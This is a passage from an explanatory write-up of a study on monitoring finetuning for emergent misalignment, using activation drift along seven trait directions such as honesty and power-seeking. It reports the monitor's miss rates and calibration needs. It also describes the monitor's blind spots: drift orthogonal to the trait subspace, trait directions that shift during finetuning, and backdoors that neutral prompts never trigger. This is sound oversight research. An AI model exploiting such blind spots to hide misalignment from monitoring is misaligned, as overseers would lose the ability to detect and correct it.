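| Seven principal components of drift | Ridge regression | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Seven principal components of drift | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Size of the drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

With a random forest, the trait monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, while a monitor using only the size of the drift missed 52. The choice of directions mattered. The miss rate was 43.9% with seven random directions and 36.9% with seven concepts unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour.

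The traits' advantage over principal components depends on the prediction method. With ridge regression, the two missed similar shares of the dangerous checkpoints, but the traits raised ten times as many false alarms. The traits' best result, which used a nonlinear method, was much better than the components' best. This was despite the table favoring the components, since Nghiem and colleagues picked the components' best method by its results on the test data.

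The direction with the most movement was less informative than honesty alone. This direction, a combination of the seven traits that was mainly lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs. Used alone, the size of the movement along it missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, while honesty missed 2.8%. But no trait set can be assumed safe, because a monitor using harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 29%, including every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint.

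### Benign drift and the need for calibration

A monitor that responded to any large change would raise many false alarms, because harmless finetuning also moves the activations. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by finetuning each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones in LLaMA and 65% as much in Qwen. Yet at most 0.5% of the final models' answers were misaligned after training on safe answers, compared with 7–26% after training on dangerous ones. The trait monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. It could distinguish the two kinds of finetuning because they produced different profiles across the seven traits, which the size of the drift doesn't measure.

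Calibrating the monitor requires labelled finetuning runs with enough dangerous checkpoints. Two of the three test datasets contained bad professional or financial advice, similar to the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all harmful advice from the calibration data but kept the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the harmful-advice runs. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68%. This left almost no dangerous examples for calibration in three of the four models, and for those three the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint.

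A calibrated monitor also doesn't always work on another model or training method. Monitors calibrated on the smaller models worked well on Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating on that model's runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

The monitor missed about 22% when the original four models were finetuned by updating all their weights instead of using LoRA. With LoRA, the drift built up over roughly 60 steps, but with full finetuning it levelled off within ten, and after that its size no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before finetuning, and recalibration didn't make it reliable.

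The trait directions are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on the wording of the system prompts. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased the prompts, the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones (an angle of 28°). The share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same 6% threshold.

The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is that it takes much less computation than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, so researchers can run the full evaluation only on the checkpoints it flags.

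### What a fixed subspace can't detect

Movement at right angles to all seven trait directions leaves every trait score unchanged, however large it is. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, activations can therefore move undetected in 4,089 dimensions. Only about 0.2% of a random change's squared length would lie inside the trait subspace. The good results on the test data suggest that emergent misalignment usually moves activations within this subspace, but they don't show that other kinds of misalignment would.

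Finetuning could also cause the model to represent honesty along a new direction. The old direction would still give a score, but that score might no longer track honesty. Repeating the first phase on a later checkpoint and measuring the angle between the old and new directions would reveal this change. The angle between directions from the original and paraphrased prompts would provide a baseline.

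The choice of prompts also limits what the method can detect. A model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, might look normal on all 115 neutral prompts. Nghiem and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

The baselines didn't include CKA, so it is unknown how many of the dangerous checkpoints it would have caught. CKA measures a different kind of change from the trait monitor. The monitor averages the activations over all the prompts, so it only detects movement of that average, which CKA's centering step removes. If finetuning added the same vector to every prompt's activations, the trait scores could change a great deal while CKA stayed at exactly 1. CKA could fall without any change in the trait scores if finetuning rearranged the activations around an unchanged average.
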